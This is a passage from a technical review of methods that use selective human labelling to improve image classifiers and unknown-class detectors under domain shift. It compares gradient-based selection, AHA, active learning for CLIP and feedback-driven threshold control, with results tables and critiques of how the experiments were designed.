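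The table shows how several methods perform without human labels for the wild data. The accuracy figures are for the noisy images. SharpDRO is a training method for domain shift that doesn't use wild data, while the three methods below it do.

| Method | Accuracy, house numbers as unknown | FPR95, house numbers | Accuracy, textures as unknown | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.05% | 35.59% | 75.05% | 52.79% |
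| SharpDRO | 79.03% | 21.24% | 79.03% | 42.94% |
| Outlier Exposure | 37.61% | 0.84% | 44.71% | 29.36% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 2.11% | 83.14% | 39.10% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 10.86% | 85.56% | 37.15% |

Outlier Exposure rejects nearly all house numbers, but it severely reduces accuracy on noisy images. It was designed for an extra training set that contains only unknown classes. In this mixture, 90% of the images show known classes, so the model probably learns to make low-confidence predictions for noisy cars as well as house numbers.

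SCONE (Bai et al., 2023) uses wild data to train a classifier and a detector together, and keeps a margin between the known training images and the detector's boundary. Suppose the detector accepts scores above 0 and noise lowers a car's score by 3. If an ordinary car scores 1, a noisy one scores −2 and the detector rejects it. If training raises the ordinary car's score to 5, the noisy one scores 2 and the detector accepts it.

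SCONE does much better on noisy images than the other methods, but it still accepts more than a third of the textures. It has no direct information about which wild images show unknown classes, and people can provide that.

### Choosing images by their gradients

Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, look for images on which the existing classifier behaves unusually. They measure this using gradients. The gradient of an image's loss shows how training on that image would change the model's weights. Their method has five steps:

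1. Train a classifier on the labelled familiar images.
2. Compute the average gradient of these images.
3. For each wild image, treat the classifier's own answer as correct, compute the gradient and subtract the average.
4. Find the direction in which these differences are largest over all the wild images.
5. Score each image by how far its difference extends in that direction.

If $d_i$ is the difference for image $i$ and $v$ the direction from step 4, with length 1, the score is

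$$\tau_i = \langle d_i, v\rangle^2$$

When the classifier is confident, the loss is usually small, and so is the gradient. Noisy and unknown images tend to make the classifier less confident and produce larger gradients. In the published version of the paper, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) note that each gradient has only as many entries as the image vector before the final layer, which keeps the calculation manageable.

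For illustration, suppose the gradients have two entries and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Image | Difference $d_i$ | Product with $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Noisy car | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brick texture | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Woven cloth | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The brick texture gets the highest score, but the cloth gets zero even though its gradient is also far from the average. The score measures differences along only one direction, so it can miss an unusual image whose gradient differs from the average in another direction.

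Bai and colleagues compare three ways of using the scores to choose images for labelling. Top-k selection takes the $k$ images with the highest scores, where $k$ is the labelling budget. Near-boundary selection takes the images whose scores are closest to the threshold that includes 95% of familiar images. Mixed selection takes some of each. A person then labels each selected image with one of the ten category names or as unknown. The table shows the results with 100 labels and textures as the unknown class.

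| Selection | Familiar images chosen | Noisy images chosen | Unknown images chosen | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0 | 57 | 43 | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| Near-boundary | 44 | 50 | 6 | 85.12% | 41.72% |
| Mixed | 25 | 51 | 24 | 85.36% | 36.24% |

Random selection would pick about 40 familiar, 50 noisy and 10 unknown images from this mixture. Near-boundary selection picked almost the same proportions, with fewer unknown images, so the detector learned little from its labels. It did worse on both measures than SCONE, which needed no labels. Top-k selection found about four times as many unknown images as random selection would and beat SCONE on both measures.

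The paper also derives an upper limit on the classifier's error on shifted images and presents it as support for the gradient score. The simplified version in the main text includes twice the maximum possible loss. No average loss can be that high, so this version guarantees nothing. The limit also rises as the gradients of the selected images move away from those of the familiar ones, which top-k selection tends to cause. The support for the score therefore comes from the experiments.

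### Training on the answers

The labels serve two purposes. Noisy images with a category name become extra training examples for the classifier, while images marked as unknown train the detector. The detector gives each image a value $g(x)$ and should put known images above 0 and unknown ones below. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\left(\Pr_{\text{familiar}}[g(x)\le 0] + \Pr_{\text{unknown}}[g(x)>0]\right)$$

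$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\alpha$, set to 10 in the main experiments, scales the penalty for the detector's errors. If the detector rejects 5% of familiar images and accepts 20% of the labelled unknown ones, the bracket is 0.25 and adds 2.5 to the loss. The method replaces these percentages with a smooth approximation because error counts change in jumps as the weights change, which leaves no useful gradient for training.

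The bracket averages the familiar and unknown images separately, so the 43 textures from the previous table count as much in total as the 25,000 labelled familiar images. This helps explain why so few labels can change the detector.

But the detector's loss doesn't include the labelled noisy images, and FPR95 doesn't test the detector on noisy images either, because it is calculated only from familiar and unknown ones. Accuracy on noisy images measures the classifier alone. The detector could therefore reject a noisy picture of a car that the classifier labels correctly, and neither measure would show it. To test whether the system achieves both aims, researchers would need to report the share of noisy images that it both accepts and labels correctly.

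### How accuracy grows with the labelling budget

The next table shows results for the gradient method with top-k selection and textures as the unknown class. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed between 94% and 95% throughout.

| Human labels | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.05% | 52.79% |
| 0 (SCONE) | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 | 86.62% | 22.16% |
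| 500 | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 2,000 | 91.09% | 3.60% |

Going from 100 to 500 labels raises accuracy by 3.3 points and lowers FPR95 by almost 15. Going from 500 to 2,000 adds only 1.1 points of accuracy and lowers FPR95 by another 3.9. On this test, a few hundred labels provide most of the benefit. But they are used in addition to the 25,000 labelled familiar images, so the table doesn't show how well a few hundred labels would work alone.

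The remaining errors depend on the kind of shift. In tests with 13 kinds of image damage, accuracy ranged from 82.22% on frosted glass blur to 94.59% on changed brightness. The stated budget is 500 labels, but the Gaussian noise figures are identical to those given earlier for 1,000 labels, so the actual budget is unclear.

### AHA and the point where known and unknown images mix

Top-k selection can waste labels if unknown images are common. The highest-scoring images may then nearly all be textures, leaving few noisy images to train the classifier. Near-boundary selection has the opposite problem when its threshold falls among images from known categories. A developer can't tell in advance which problem will occur, because the proportions in the wild data are unknown.

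*AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024), short for Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning, uses the labels themselves to find a better place to search. It ranks the wild images from most ordinary to most unusual, using any existing score. Most images near the ordinary end show known categories, while most near the unusual end show unknown ones. AHA looks for the point where the two are equally frequent. "Known" includes both familiar and domain-shifted images, since a person would label a car "car" in either case.

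Labels for images around this point should be useful because the score can't separate known from unknown there. A detector that relied on the score would be wrong on about half of these images, so about half of the labels correct a mistake. The images also include enough known and unknown examples to train both the classifier and the detector.

To find the point, AHA counts the labelled images with scores up to each possible threshold $\mu$ and chooses the threshold at which known images outnumber unknown ones by most:

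$$\hat{\mu} = \arg\max_{\mu}\,\big(\text{known images up to }\mu - \text{unknown images up to }\mu\big)$$

Here is the rule applied to ten labelled images with invented scores.

| Score | Person's label | Known so far | Unknown so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.12 | ship | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.20 | dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.31 | unknown | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.38 | car | 4 | 1 | 3 |
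| **0.47** | **frog** | **5** | **1** | **4** |
| 0.55 | unknown | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.63 | unknown | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.78 | truck | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | unknown | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The difference grows while known images are more common and shrinks once unknown images become more common. It peaks at 4, so the estimated threshold is 0.47. The unknown image at 0.31 and the truck at 0.78 are exceptions, but they don't move the peak.

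An ordinary binary search would handle such exceptions badly because it labels one image near the middle of the range and discards half of the range based on that single label. If it labeled the image at 0.31, it would treat unknown images as already dominant there and look for the threshold further down. AHA uses a noisy binary search, which narrows the range only when the labels collected so far provide enough statistical evidence.

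With a budget of 500, the procedure works as follows:

1. AHA starts with the full range of scores.
2. It picks a random unlabelled image within the current range and asks a person for its label.
3. It updates the range so that it still contains the threshold with high probability, then repeats step 2 until people have labelled 250 images.
4. It estimates the threshold using the counting rule.
5. People label the 125 remaining images just below the threshold and the 125 just above it.

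The classifier and the detector then train on all 500 labels with the same combined loss as the gradient method. People have to provide the first 250 labels one at a time, because the range can change after every answer. With top-k selection, they can divide up the entire list and label it in parallel.

### AHA, top-k and near-boundary selection at 500 labels

Bai and colleagues compared the selection methods on a mixture of 30% familiar images, 40% noisy images and 30% textures. Every method used the energy score, which is calculated from the classifier's scores for all the categories. For the last row, the researchers located the ideal region using the true labels, which a user wouldn't have.

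| Selection | Familiar | Noisy | Unknown | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.44% | 8.47% |
| Near-boundary | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.55% | 9.50% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.80% | 4.69% |
| Ideal region, using true labels | 14 | 237 | 249 | 88.93% | 4.81% |

AHA does better than top-k and near-boundary selection on both measures and about as well as the version that uses true labels. The search uses half the labeling budget, but little of it is wasted because those labels are also concentrated in a useful region.

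Near-boundary selection gives higher accuracy than top-k here, but it did worse in the earlier test with 100 labels. The mixture, the score and the budget all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that neither method is a safe default for a developer who doesn't know the mixture.

The choice of method matters most when labels are scarce, as results for the same mixture show.

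| Human labels | Top-k, accuracy | AHA, accuracy | Top-k, FPR95 | AHA, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.77% | 85.07% | 17.55% | 14.78% |
| 500 | 85.44% | 88.80% | 8.47% | 4.69% |
| 1,000 | 88.32% | 89.46% | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| 2,000 | 89.87% | 90.46% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

AHA with 500 labels beats top-k with 1,000 on both measures, so it halves the labelling work at that point. With 2,000 labels, their accuracy differs by only 0.6 points.

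### How much of the gain comes from choosing?

The comparisons so far don't show how much it helps to choose which images people label instead of picking them at random. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* tests random selection with 1,000 labels, on the mixture with 10% textures. *AHA* repeats that result and reports most of the same scores for its own selection method, so the results can be compared directly across the two papers.

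| Score used to rank images | Highest scores first, accuracy | Highest scores first, FPR95 | AHA, accuracy | AHA, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 90.31% | 4.91% | 90.51% | 5.63% |
| Margin between the top two labels | 90.31% | 6.37% | 90.10% | 4.15% |
| Lowest confidence | 90.22% | 8.44% | 90.08% | 5.29% |
| Entropy | 90.02% | 8.19% | 89.99% | 5.35% |
| Energy | 88.75% | 10.89% | 89.58% | 6.37% |
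| None (random selection) | 89.22% | 9.45% | 89.22% | 9.45% |

Labeling randomly chosen examples provides about nine tenths of the improvement in both accuracy and FPR95. Ordinary training without these labels gave 75.05% accuracy and an FPR95 of 52.79%. Labeling a thousand random examples raised accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered FPR95 by 43.3. Choosing the examples by gradient instead raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and lowered FPR95 by another 4.5. Random selection also did much better than SCONE, which gave 85.56% accuracy and an FPR95 of 37.15%.

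The selection method can still matter. Selecting images by gradient score roughly halves the number of textures wrongly accepted, from 95 to 49 in every 1,000. But selecting the images with the highest energy scores gave lower accuracy and a higher FPR95 than random selection. BADGE, an established method that selects images that are informative and different from each other, lowered FPR95 slightly to 8.77% but also lowered accuracy to 88.68%.

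AHA's selection reduces FPR95 for four of the five scores but not for the gradient score, so AHA and the gradient method are nearly interchangeable on this mixture with a budget of 1,000. The margin score has a lower FPR95 than the gradient score, although *AHA* describes the gradient score as the best overall in both accuracy and FPR95.

The comparisons at 100 and 500 labels don't include random selection, though choosing which images to label should matter most at those sizes. Choosing would probably also help more when unknown classes are rare. If only 1% of wild images show unknown classes, 500 random labels would include about five such images, and a detector can't learn much from five examples. In the experiments, the share was 10% or 30%.

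Labels on randomly chosen images can also show how well a system works. If people label 1,000 random wild images, 100 turn out to be unknown and the detector accepts 20 of these, its error rate on unknown images is about 20%. Images chosen because they are difficult would give a misleading estimate. Developers need this estimate because they normally set thresholds using known images alone. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that a threshold set to accept 95% of known images can let through 60% to 96% of unknown ones. Its method uses human feedback to control this error. It may be sensible to spend part of the labelling budget on chosen images for training and keep some random ones for testing.

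### Results across several unknown datasets

Both papers also compared their methods with SCONE on five collections of unknown images, again with 1,000 labels. Three of the collections, LSUN-C (cropped images), LSUN-R (resized images) and Places365, contain pictures of scenes.

| Unknown images | SCONE, accuracy | SCONE, FPR95 | Gradient method, accuracy | Gradient method, FPR95 | AHA, accuracy | AHA, FPR95 |
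|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.69% | 10.86% | 88.26% | 0.12% | 89.01% | 0.08% |
| LSUN-C | 84.58% | 10.23% | 90.63% | 0.07% | 90.69% | 0.02% |
| LSUN-R | 80.31% | 0.87% | 91.08% | 0.07% | 90.86% | 0.07% |
| Textures | 85.56% | 37.15% | 90.31% | 4.91% | 90.51% | 5.63% |
| Places365 | 85.21% | 37.56% | 89.16% | 15.70% | 88.93% | 11.88% |
| Average | 84.07% | 19.33% | 89.89% | 4.17% | 90.00% | 3.54% |

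The average gains over SCONE are large, at almost 6 points of accuracy and more than 15 points of FPR95. *AHA* reports a smaller accuracy gain, 5.05 points, because it gives SCONE's average as 84.95%, but the five individual figures average 84.07%. The paper attributes these results to "a few hundred" human labels, although the comparison used 1,000. A few hundred labels would probably have been enough to beat SCONE on textures, where the gradient method did so with 100.

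### Are the unknown classes still unknown?

The near-perfect figures for house numbers and LSUN come from an easier task than rejecting images from a new source, because the wild data and the test set draw their unknown images from the same collection. With LSUN-C, for example, 70% of the pictures went into the wild data and the validation set, and the rest became the test set. The detector trains on some scenes that people have marked as unknown, then has to reject other scenes from the same source.

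For the self-driving car, this is like labelling a few dozen deer and then testing whether the system rejects other deer. That is useful if deer are common on the road, but it doesn't show whether the system would reject a kangaroo. A stronger test would train the detector on labelled textures and then measure how often it accepts house numbers.

The same problem affects domain shift. The main experiments train and test on the same kind of noise, so they measure how quickly a model learns a disturbance from labelled examples, not how well it handles one it has never seen. This may not matter to a developer whose new setting stays much the same, but in a setting that keeps changing, people would have to keep labelling.

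### The comparison on PACS

Both methods also did well on the four styles of PACS. That comparison used a ResNet-50, which is larger than the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.2% | 84.7% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| VNE | 96.7% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| HYPO | 97.7% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 89.0% |
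| Gradient method | 98.5% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AHA | 98.7% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.7% |

VNE and HYPO are domain-generalisation methods, so they don't train on the test style. The gradient method and AHA are designed to use human labels for images from the setting where the model will work. If the wild data for the sketch test included sketches, these two methods would have trained on labelled sketches of dogs and horses, and the other methods would not.

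The main texts of the two papers omit the number of labels used on PACS and the contents of the wild data, so the size of this advantage is unclear. The gains were largest on cartoons and sketches, the styles least like photographs, where labelled examples of the style should help most. A fair comparison would give ordinary training the same number of randomly chosen labels from the test style. Without that comparison, the PACS results can't show that the selection methods are better than other ways of handling a new style.

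### Labels from datasets instead of people

Neither paper describes people labelling images for these experiments. CIFAR-10 and the other datasets already have labels, and an experiment can simulate a human answer by revealing the stored label. *AHA* defines the human assistant as a source of "ground truth" labels. The experiments therefore measure the value of correct labels and leave out the mistakes people make.

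Those mistakes could affect the detector more than the classifier. With 100 labels and top-k selection, 57 images were noisy and 43 were unknown. If a person couldn't recognise six of the noisy images and marked them as unknown, the detector would learn from 49 "unknown" images, 12% of which showed known categories. The classifier would only lose six training examples. Such mistakes are plausible because CIFAR-10 images are just 32 pixels wide and the noise hides some of their detail.

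AHA selects images that are hard to tell apart by the detector's score, so it may be more exposed to such errors. Those images aren't necessarily hard for people, though, who can easily tell a brick wall from a frog even when the two get similar scores. Similar categories, such as wolves and dogs, would be a harder test of both the method and the people, but pairing CIFAR-10 with textures or house numbers doesn't test this.

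### What CLIP would have to gain

These results may not carry over to CLIP. On PACS, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached 95.8% with no labels from the dataset, more than the ResNet-50 reached with AHA's labels. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings and paintings, so labels that help a small network handle common styles would help CLIP little.

CLIP has more to gain from labels on unknown classes, since the label-free scores tested on ImageNet still fail to flag at least a fifth of unknown images on average. It could also gain on domains that are rare on the web, such as wildlife-camera photographs, which zero-shot CLIP often gets wrong. But a few hundred labels would provide far fewer examples per category in these settings than in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For instance, 500 labels could provide 50 examples for each of CIFAR-10's ten categories, but not even one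 for each of ImageNet's 1,000.

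## Does selective labelling work with CLIP and during deployment?

The experiments with wild data used small classifiers, but other researchers have tried selective labelling on CLIP. Most of their tests measure how quickly CLIP learns a new task from a few labels, without domain shift or unknown classes. Studies of human feedback during use are closer to deployment, though only some use CLIP.

### Why uncertainty sampling can fail with CLIP

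Uncertainty sampling asks people to label the images on which the model is least certain, for example those whose predictions have the highest entropy. With CLIP this tends to give an unbalanced set, because CLIP's confidence differs between categories. If its confidence is low for orchids and high for roses, people will label many orchids and hardly any roses. CLIP also predicts some categories too rarely. If it labels most sweet peas "daisy" with fair confidence, those images won't reach the annotators.

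*Active Prompt Learning in Vision Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and Lee, 2024) corrects this by spreading the labels over the categories. The true categories are unknown before labelling, so the method uses CLIP's predictions.

Safaei and Patel (2024), in *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models*, correct the probabilities instead. For each category $i$, they take the ten unlabelled images to which CLIP gives the highest probability for that category, and average those ten probabilities to get $Q_i$. They then divide by this average and rescale:

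$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i/Q_i}{\sum_j p_j/Q_j}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $Q$ is 0.95 for "daisy" and 0.2 for "sweet pea", and that CLIP gives a picture a probability of 85% for "daisy" and 15% for "sweet pea". The corrected probabilities are 54% and 46%. The entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels, so the picture now has a good chance of being sent to a person for labelling.

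A model can be uncertain about a picture just because the picture is unusual. The method therefore adds the uncertainty of a picture's nearest neighbours to its own, then groups the pictures into clusters, giving more weight to those with higher uncertainty. People label the picture closest to the centre of each cluster, and CoOp, the prompt-learning method described earlier, trains on these labels.

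### Comparisons with random selection

Safaei and Patel tested this on six specialised datasets, including textures, aircraft and satellite images, with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The table gives average accuracy after people labelled 1%, 2% or 5% of the training images. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 55.7%.

| Selection | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.1% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
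| Entropy | 53.3% | 59.6% | 66.9% |
| BADGE | 55.2% | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Safaei and Patel | 60.2% | 65.5% | 71.8% |

Plain entropy sampling does worse than random selection at every budget. The corrected method beats random selection by about three points.

When only 1% of the images are labelled, the smallest budget, the average gain over zero-shot CLIP comes entirely from EuroSAT's satellite images, where accuracy rises from 42.0% to more than 82%. Labelling randomly selected images achieves almost all of that rise. On the other five datasets, this budget lowers average accuracy by 6.3 points with random selection and by 2.7 points with the corrected method. On Textures, 1% is less than one image for each of the 47 categories, too few to learn a good prompt. With 5% labelled, both methods clearly beat zero-shot CLIP on these five datasets.

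*Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also corrects CLIP's uncertainty before selecting images, and reports gains of roughly 1 to 3% over entropy sampling. But entropy sampling scored two to four points below random selection in Safaei and Patel's tests, so the method may be no better than random selection. On a dataset of pet breeds, CLIP was less accurate after training on the selected labels than it was with no labels.

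*Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) notes that most work on selective labelling with vision-language models relies on prompt learning, which changes very little of the model. In *LabelBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned the whole CLIP image encoder. They also trained on the unlabelled images, using the model's confident predictions as provisional labels.

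Selection helps more under these conditions. On CIFAR-10, a model needed 10,000 random labels to reach 97.75% accuracy but only 2,750 selected ones. On ImageNet, 400,000 random labels gave 76.1% accuracy, and the same number chosen by lowest confidence gave 77.4%. Entropy sampling also beat random selection by one point, probably because 400,000 labels cover every category well even if the selection is uneven.

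Zhang and colleagues report a much larger gain on a different task, labelling the whole collection of about 1.28 million training images. When people label 400,000 images and the model labels the rest, 90.1% of all the labels are correct with selection and 83.4% without. On the images the model labels, it is right about 86% of the time with selection and 76% without. The two models differ by only 1.3 points on new images, so most of this gain comes from having people label the difficult images, which leaves the easy ones to the model.

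Neither comparison tests robustness. Safaei and Patel train and test on the same six datasets with complete label lists. *LabelBench* includes wildlife-camera and satellite collections designed for testing domain shift, but Zhang and colleagues use only the test images that match the training data.

*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies selective labelling to unlabelled images from both known and new categories, which the model has to sort. With 500 labels on a dataset of 200 bird species, half of them new, accuracy on the new species was 25.5 points higher than with a method that didn't use these labels. The classifier learns a vector for each category instead of taking it from a text encoder, so we can't tell from this result how much a CLIP user would gain. Once someone had identified a new species, a CLIP user could add its name to the label list.

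### Asking people while the system runs

So far people have labelled a fixed collection before the model goes into use. In active test-time adaptation, the model classifies a batch of incoming images, people label a few of them, and the model adjusts before the next batch arrives. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested one such method, SimATTA, on PACS. A conventional classifier trained on photographs had to classify art paintings, then cartoons, then sketches. Tent and EATA adapt without labels, Tent by minimising entropy.

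| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Tent | 67.3% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| EATA | 67.0% | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| SimATTA, up to 300 labels | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| SimATTA, up to 500 labels | 77.9% | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The labels help most on sketches, which come last, and they also keep the model from drifting. When Tent made ten updates per batch instead of one, its accuracy on sketches fell to 20.2%, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 99.7% before the stream to 62.6% after it. SimATTA with 300 labels still recognised 98.8% of photographs. But the methods it was compared with had no labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing images well from the benefit of having labels. Zero-shot CLIP is also already far more accurate on PACS than this classifier is after adaptation.

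People can also just mark the model's label right or wrong, as in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025). This is quicker than finding the correct name in a list of 1,000, but it gives the model less information, since "wrong" rules out only one label. The paper's method, BiTTA, treats the answers as rewards, as in reinforcement learning, so the model becomes more likely to repeat a right label on similar images and less likely to repeat a wrong one. People check only the images the model is uncertain about. For the rest, BiTTA trains the model on its own confident predictions, which could reinforce errors that no person has seen.

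### A memory of human answers for CLIP

Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, tested feedback during use on CLIP itself. They assume that the system has to answer before a person can reply, so a label can only improve later answers. Their method, ACTOR, leaves CLIP's weights alone and stores the labelled images in a memory. For each new image it works as follows:

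1. If the entropy of CLIP's prediction is below 0.2, ACTOR keeps the prediction.
2. Otherwise it finds the two most similar images in memory. If they have the same label and their average cosine similarity to the new image is above 0.85, it uses that label.
3. If not, it keeps CLIP's prediction and asks a person to label the image for future use.

People label at most 10% of the images. After that limit is reached, ACTOR uses a looser fallback for step 3, taking the label of the single nearest stored image if that label is among the model's five most likely ones.

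The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 encoder. TDA is a label-free method that keeps a similar memory but fills it with the model's own predictions.

| Method | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Ten specialised datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.8% | 54.7% | 75.4% | 44.1% | 61.9% |
| CLIP with ACTOR | 59.7% | 55.9% | 76.3% | 50.3% | 70.7% |
| TDA | 64.4% | 60.1% | 80.5% | 51.0% | 68.1% |
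| TDA with ACTOR | 64.5% | 60.7% | 80.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |

Human labels help a lot on specialised tasks. Adding ACTOR to zero-shot CLIP raises its EuroSAT score from 44.3% to 80.6%. Under domain shift, the gain is small except on sketches. ImageNetV2 has only ten images per category, so a 10% labelling budget covers about one image in each, and two neighbours with the same label will be rare.

Better prompts raised accuracy more than human labels did on the four shifted datasets. TDA averaged 59.4% with the plain prompt "a photo of a" plus the category name, and 64.0% with prompts written for each dataset. Adding ACTOR to TDA with the dataset-specific prompts raised the average by only another 1.3 points, although people labelled up to 5,000 sketches and 3,000 renditions for it.

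How a system uses the labels also matters. When Bang and colleagues repeatedly trained CLIP's prompt on the labels, average accuracy on the four shifted sets fell from 58.5% to 56.2%. ACTOR raised it to 60.5% with the same labels. ACTOR's requirement that two neighbours agree and lie close by also prevents many mistakes. In a test on five datasets, 5.3% of its corrections replaced a right answer with a wrong one, compared with 13.7% for a simple vote among the five nearest labelled images.

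The benefit varies between models. On EuroSAT, ACTOR raised SigLIP's accuracy from 33.9% to only 34.3%. Bang and colleagues compared their way of choosing images with random selection only on one flower dataset, so we can't tell how much the choice contributes on the other datasets. Their tests also contain no objects outside the label list.

### Controlling how many unknown images get through

Applications that can wait for an answer can more simply let a person decide the doubtful cases, but it is hard to tell which cases are doubtful. The usual thresholds can let most unknown images through, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use people's answers to set theirs during deployment.

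People review every image that scores at or below the threshold, plus a random fifth of those above it. Without these random checks the system would never learn about unknown images that it had accepted. Because people see only a fifth of the accepted images, each unknown one they find there counts five times. The new threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\lambda) + \psi \le \alpha$$

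Here $\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\lambda)$ is the estimated share of unknown images that score above $\lambda$, $\alpha$ is the limit the user has chosen, such as 5%, and $\psi$ is a safety margin that shrinks as people find more unknown images. If the estimate at some threshold is 3% and the margin is 3 points, the total is 6%, so the system needs a higher threshold. Once the margin shrinks to 2 points, the system can use the lower one. The system starts at the maximum threshold, so that people review everything, and lowers it from there.

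Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true rate stays within the limit at all times if the data don't change and people's answers are correct. The margin in the proof is very cautious, so their experiments use a smaller one, whose size they chose by simulation. With this margin, the rate stayed below 5% in the tests with unchanging data. They tried six existing scores for detecting unknown classes, none designed for CLIP.

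A new kind of unknown image can push the system over its limit, but a change in the share of unknown images, or in the known ones, can't. Many of the new images may score above the current threshold, and the estimate won't show this for a while because it still rests mostly on old answers. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use only the most recent unknown images, such as the last 5,000 or 10,000. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit, the system treats the data as changed. It can then discard its old answers and send every image to people again. Until the change is detected, the system exceeds the limit. A shorter window allows earlier detection but leaves a wider margin, so people have to review more images when the data aren't changing.

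*ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to adapt the score as well as the threshold. With a better score, people would have to review fewer known images for the same level of safety.

### How many images would people have to review?

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, and 500 of them (5%) show unknown classes. Vishwakarma and colleagues quote error rates of 60% to 96% for ordinary thresholds. At those rates, the system would accept 300 to 480 of these images as known classes every day.

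The next table compares an ordinary threshold with one that accepts only 5% of unknown images. The first two rows use the score distributions from Vishwakarma and colleagues' synthetic tests, two bell curves that overlap moderately. The last two are rough estimates for CLIP with MCM, the detector with an average FPR95 of 42.7% on ImageNet, based on the assumption that its scores also form two equally wide bell curves. This assumption implies an AUROC of 90.2%, close to the measured 90.8%.

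| Scores and threshold | Known images below threshold | Unknown images below threshold | Random checks | Total reviews | Unknown images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, accepts 95% of known | 475 | 445 | 0 | 920 | 55 |
| Synthetic, accepts 5% of unknown | 1,039 | 475 | 1,697 | 3,211 | 20 |
| CLIP, accepts 95% of known | 475 | 286 | 0 | 761 | 214 |
| CLIP, accepts 5% of unknown | 4,057 | 475 | 1,094 | 5,626 | 20 |

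With CLIP, people would have to look at more than half of the images to keep the rate at 5%. At an assumed ten seconds per image, that is almost 16 hours of work a day. The workload depends mainly on how well the score separates known from unknown images, and no threshold can make up for a weak score. In the second row, random checks are more than half of the work. A user could check fewer accepted images, but the safety margin would then shrink more slowly.

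The system also saves no work at first, because people must review every image until the threshold can move. In the synthetic tests, this took an average of 1,770 images when 20% were unknown, 7,054 when 5% were, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In each case, people had found about 350 unknown images by then. If only one image in 1,000 were unknown, finding that many would take about 350,000 images, or five weeks of complete review at 10,000 a day.

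The limit applies only to unknown classes. If the system accepts a sketch of a lion and labels it "dog", the sketch still counts as a known image that the detector handled correctly. To control errors under domain shift, the system would need a separate estimate of how often accepted labels are wrong. Reviewers could provide this estimate by also correcting labels during the same random checks.

### Wrong answers, late answers and cost

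Small rates of human error can make the rule set the wrong threshold. In the second row of the table, if people mistake 1% of known images for unknown ones, they make about 17 such errors a day among the accepted images they check, and each counts five times. The estimated share of unknown images getting through then rises from 5% to about 18%. The system would raise its threshold and send people far more images than necessary. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if people overlook the unknown images that most resemble known ones, the estimate will be too low and the system will exceed its limit undetected.

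ACTOR is partly protected against isolated labelling errors, because it overrides CLIP only when two stored images have the same label. This doesn't help if annotators consistently confuse two similar species, and after the budget runs out, the fallback relies on only one stored label. Bang and colleagues expect ACTOR to work less well when labels are unreliable.

On ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 images, a delay of 1,000 images between asking an annotator for a label and receiving it made almost no difference to accuracy. On a set of fewer than 2,000 texture images, the same delay lowered accuracy from about 46% to 42%, because half the stream had passed before the first label arrived. Slow annotators are therefore acceptable for a steady stream, but short tasks and tasks whose images keep changing need quick ones.

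With the right design, computing costs little compared with human labelling. In *LabelBench*, retraining the whole model after every round of labels took 2,000 GPU hours for 12 runs on ImageNet. Training only a small network on top of CLIP to choose the images, and the whole model once at the end, took 162 GPU hours and gave almost the same test accuracy. The second method costs about $40 per run in computing, while the 600,000 labels used in each run would cost $6,000 even at an assumed one cent each.

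### Errors the system never asks about

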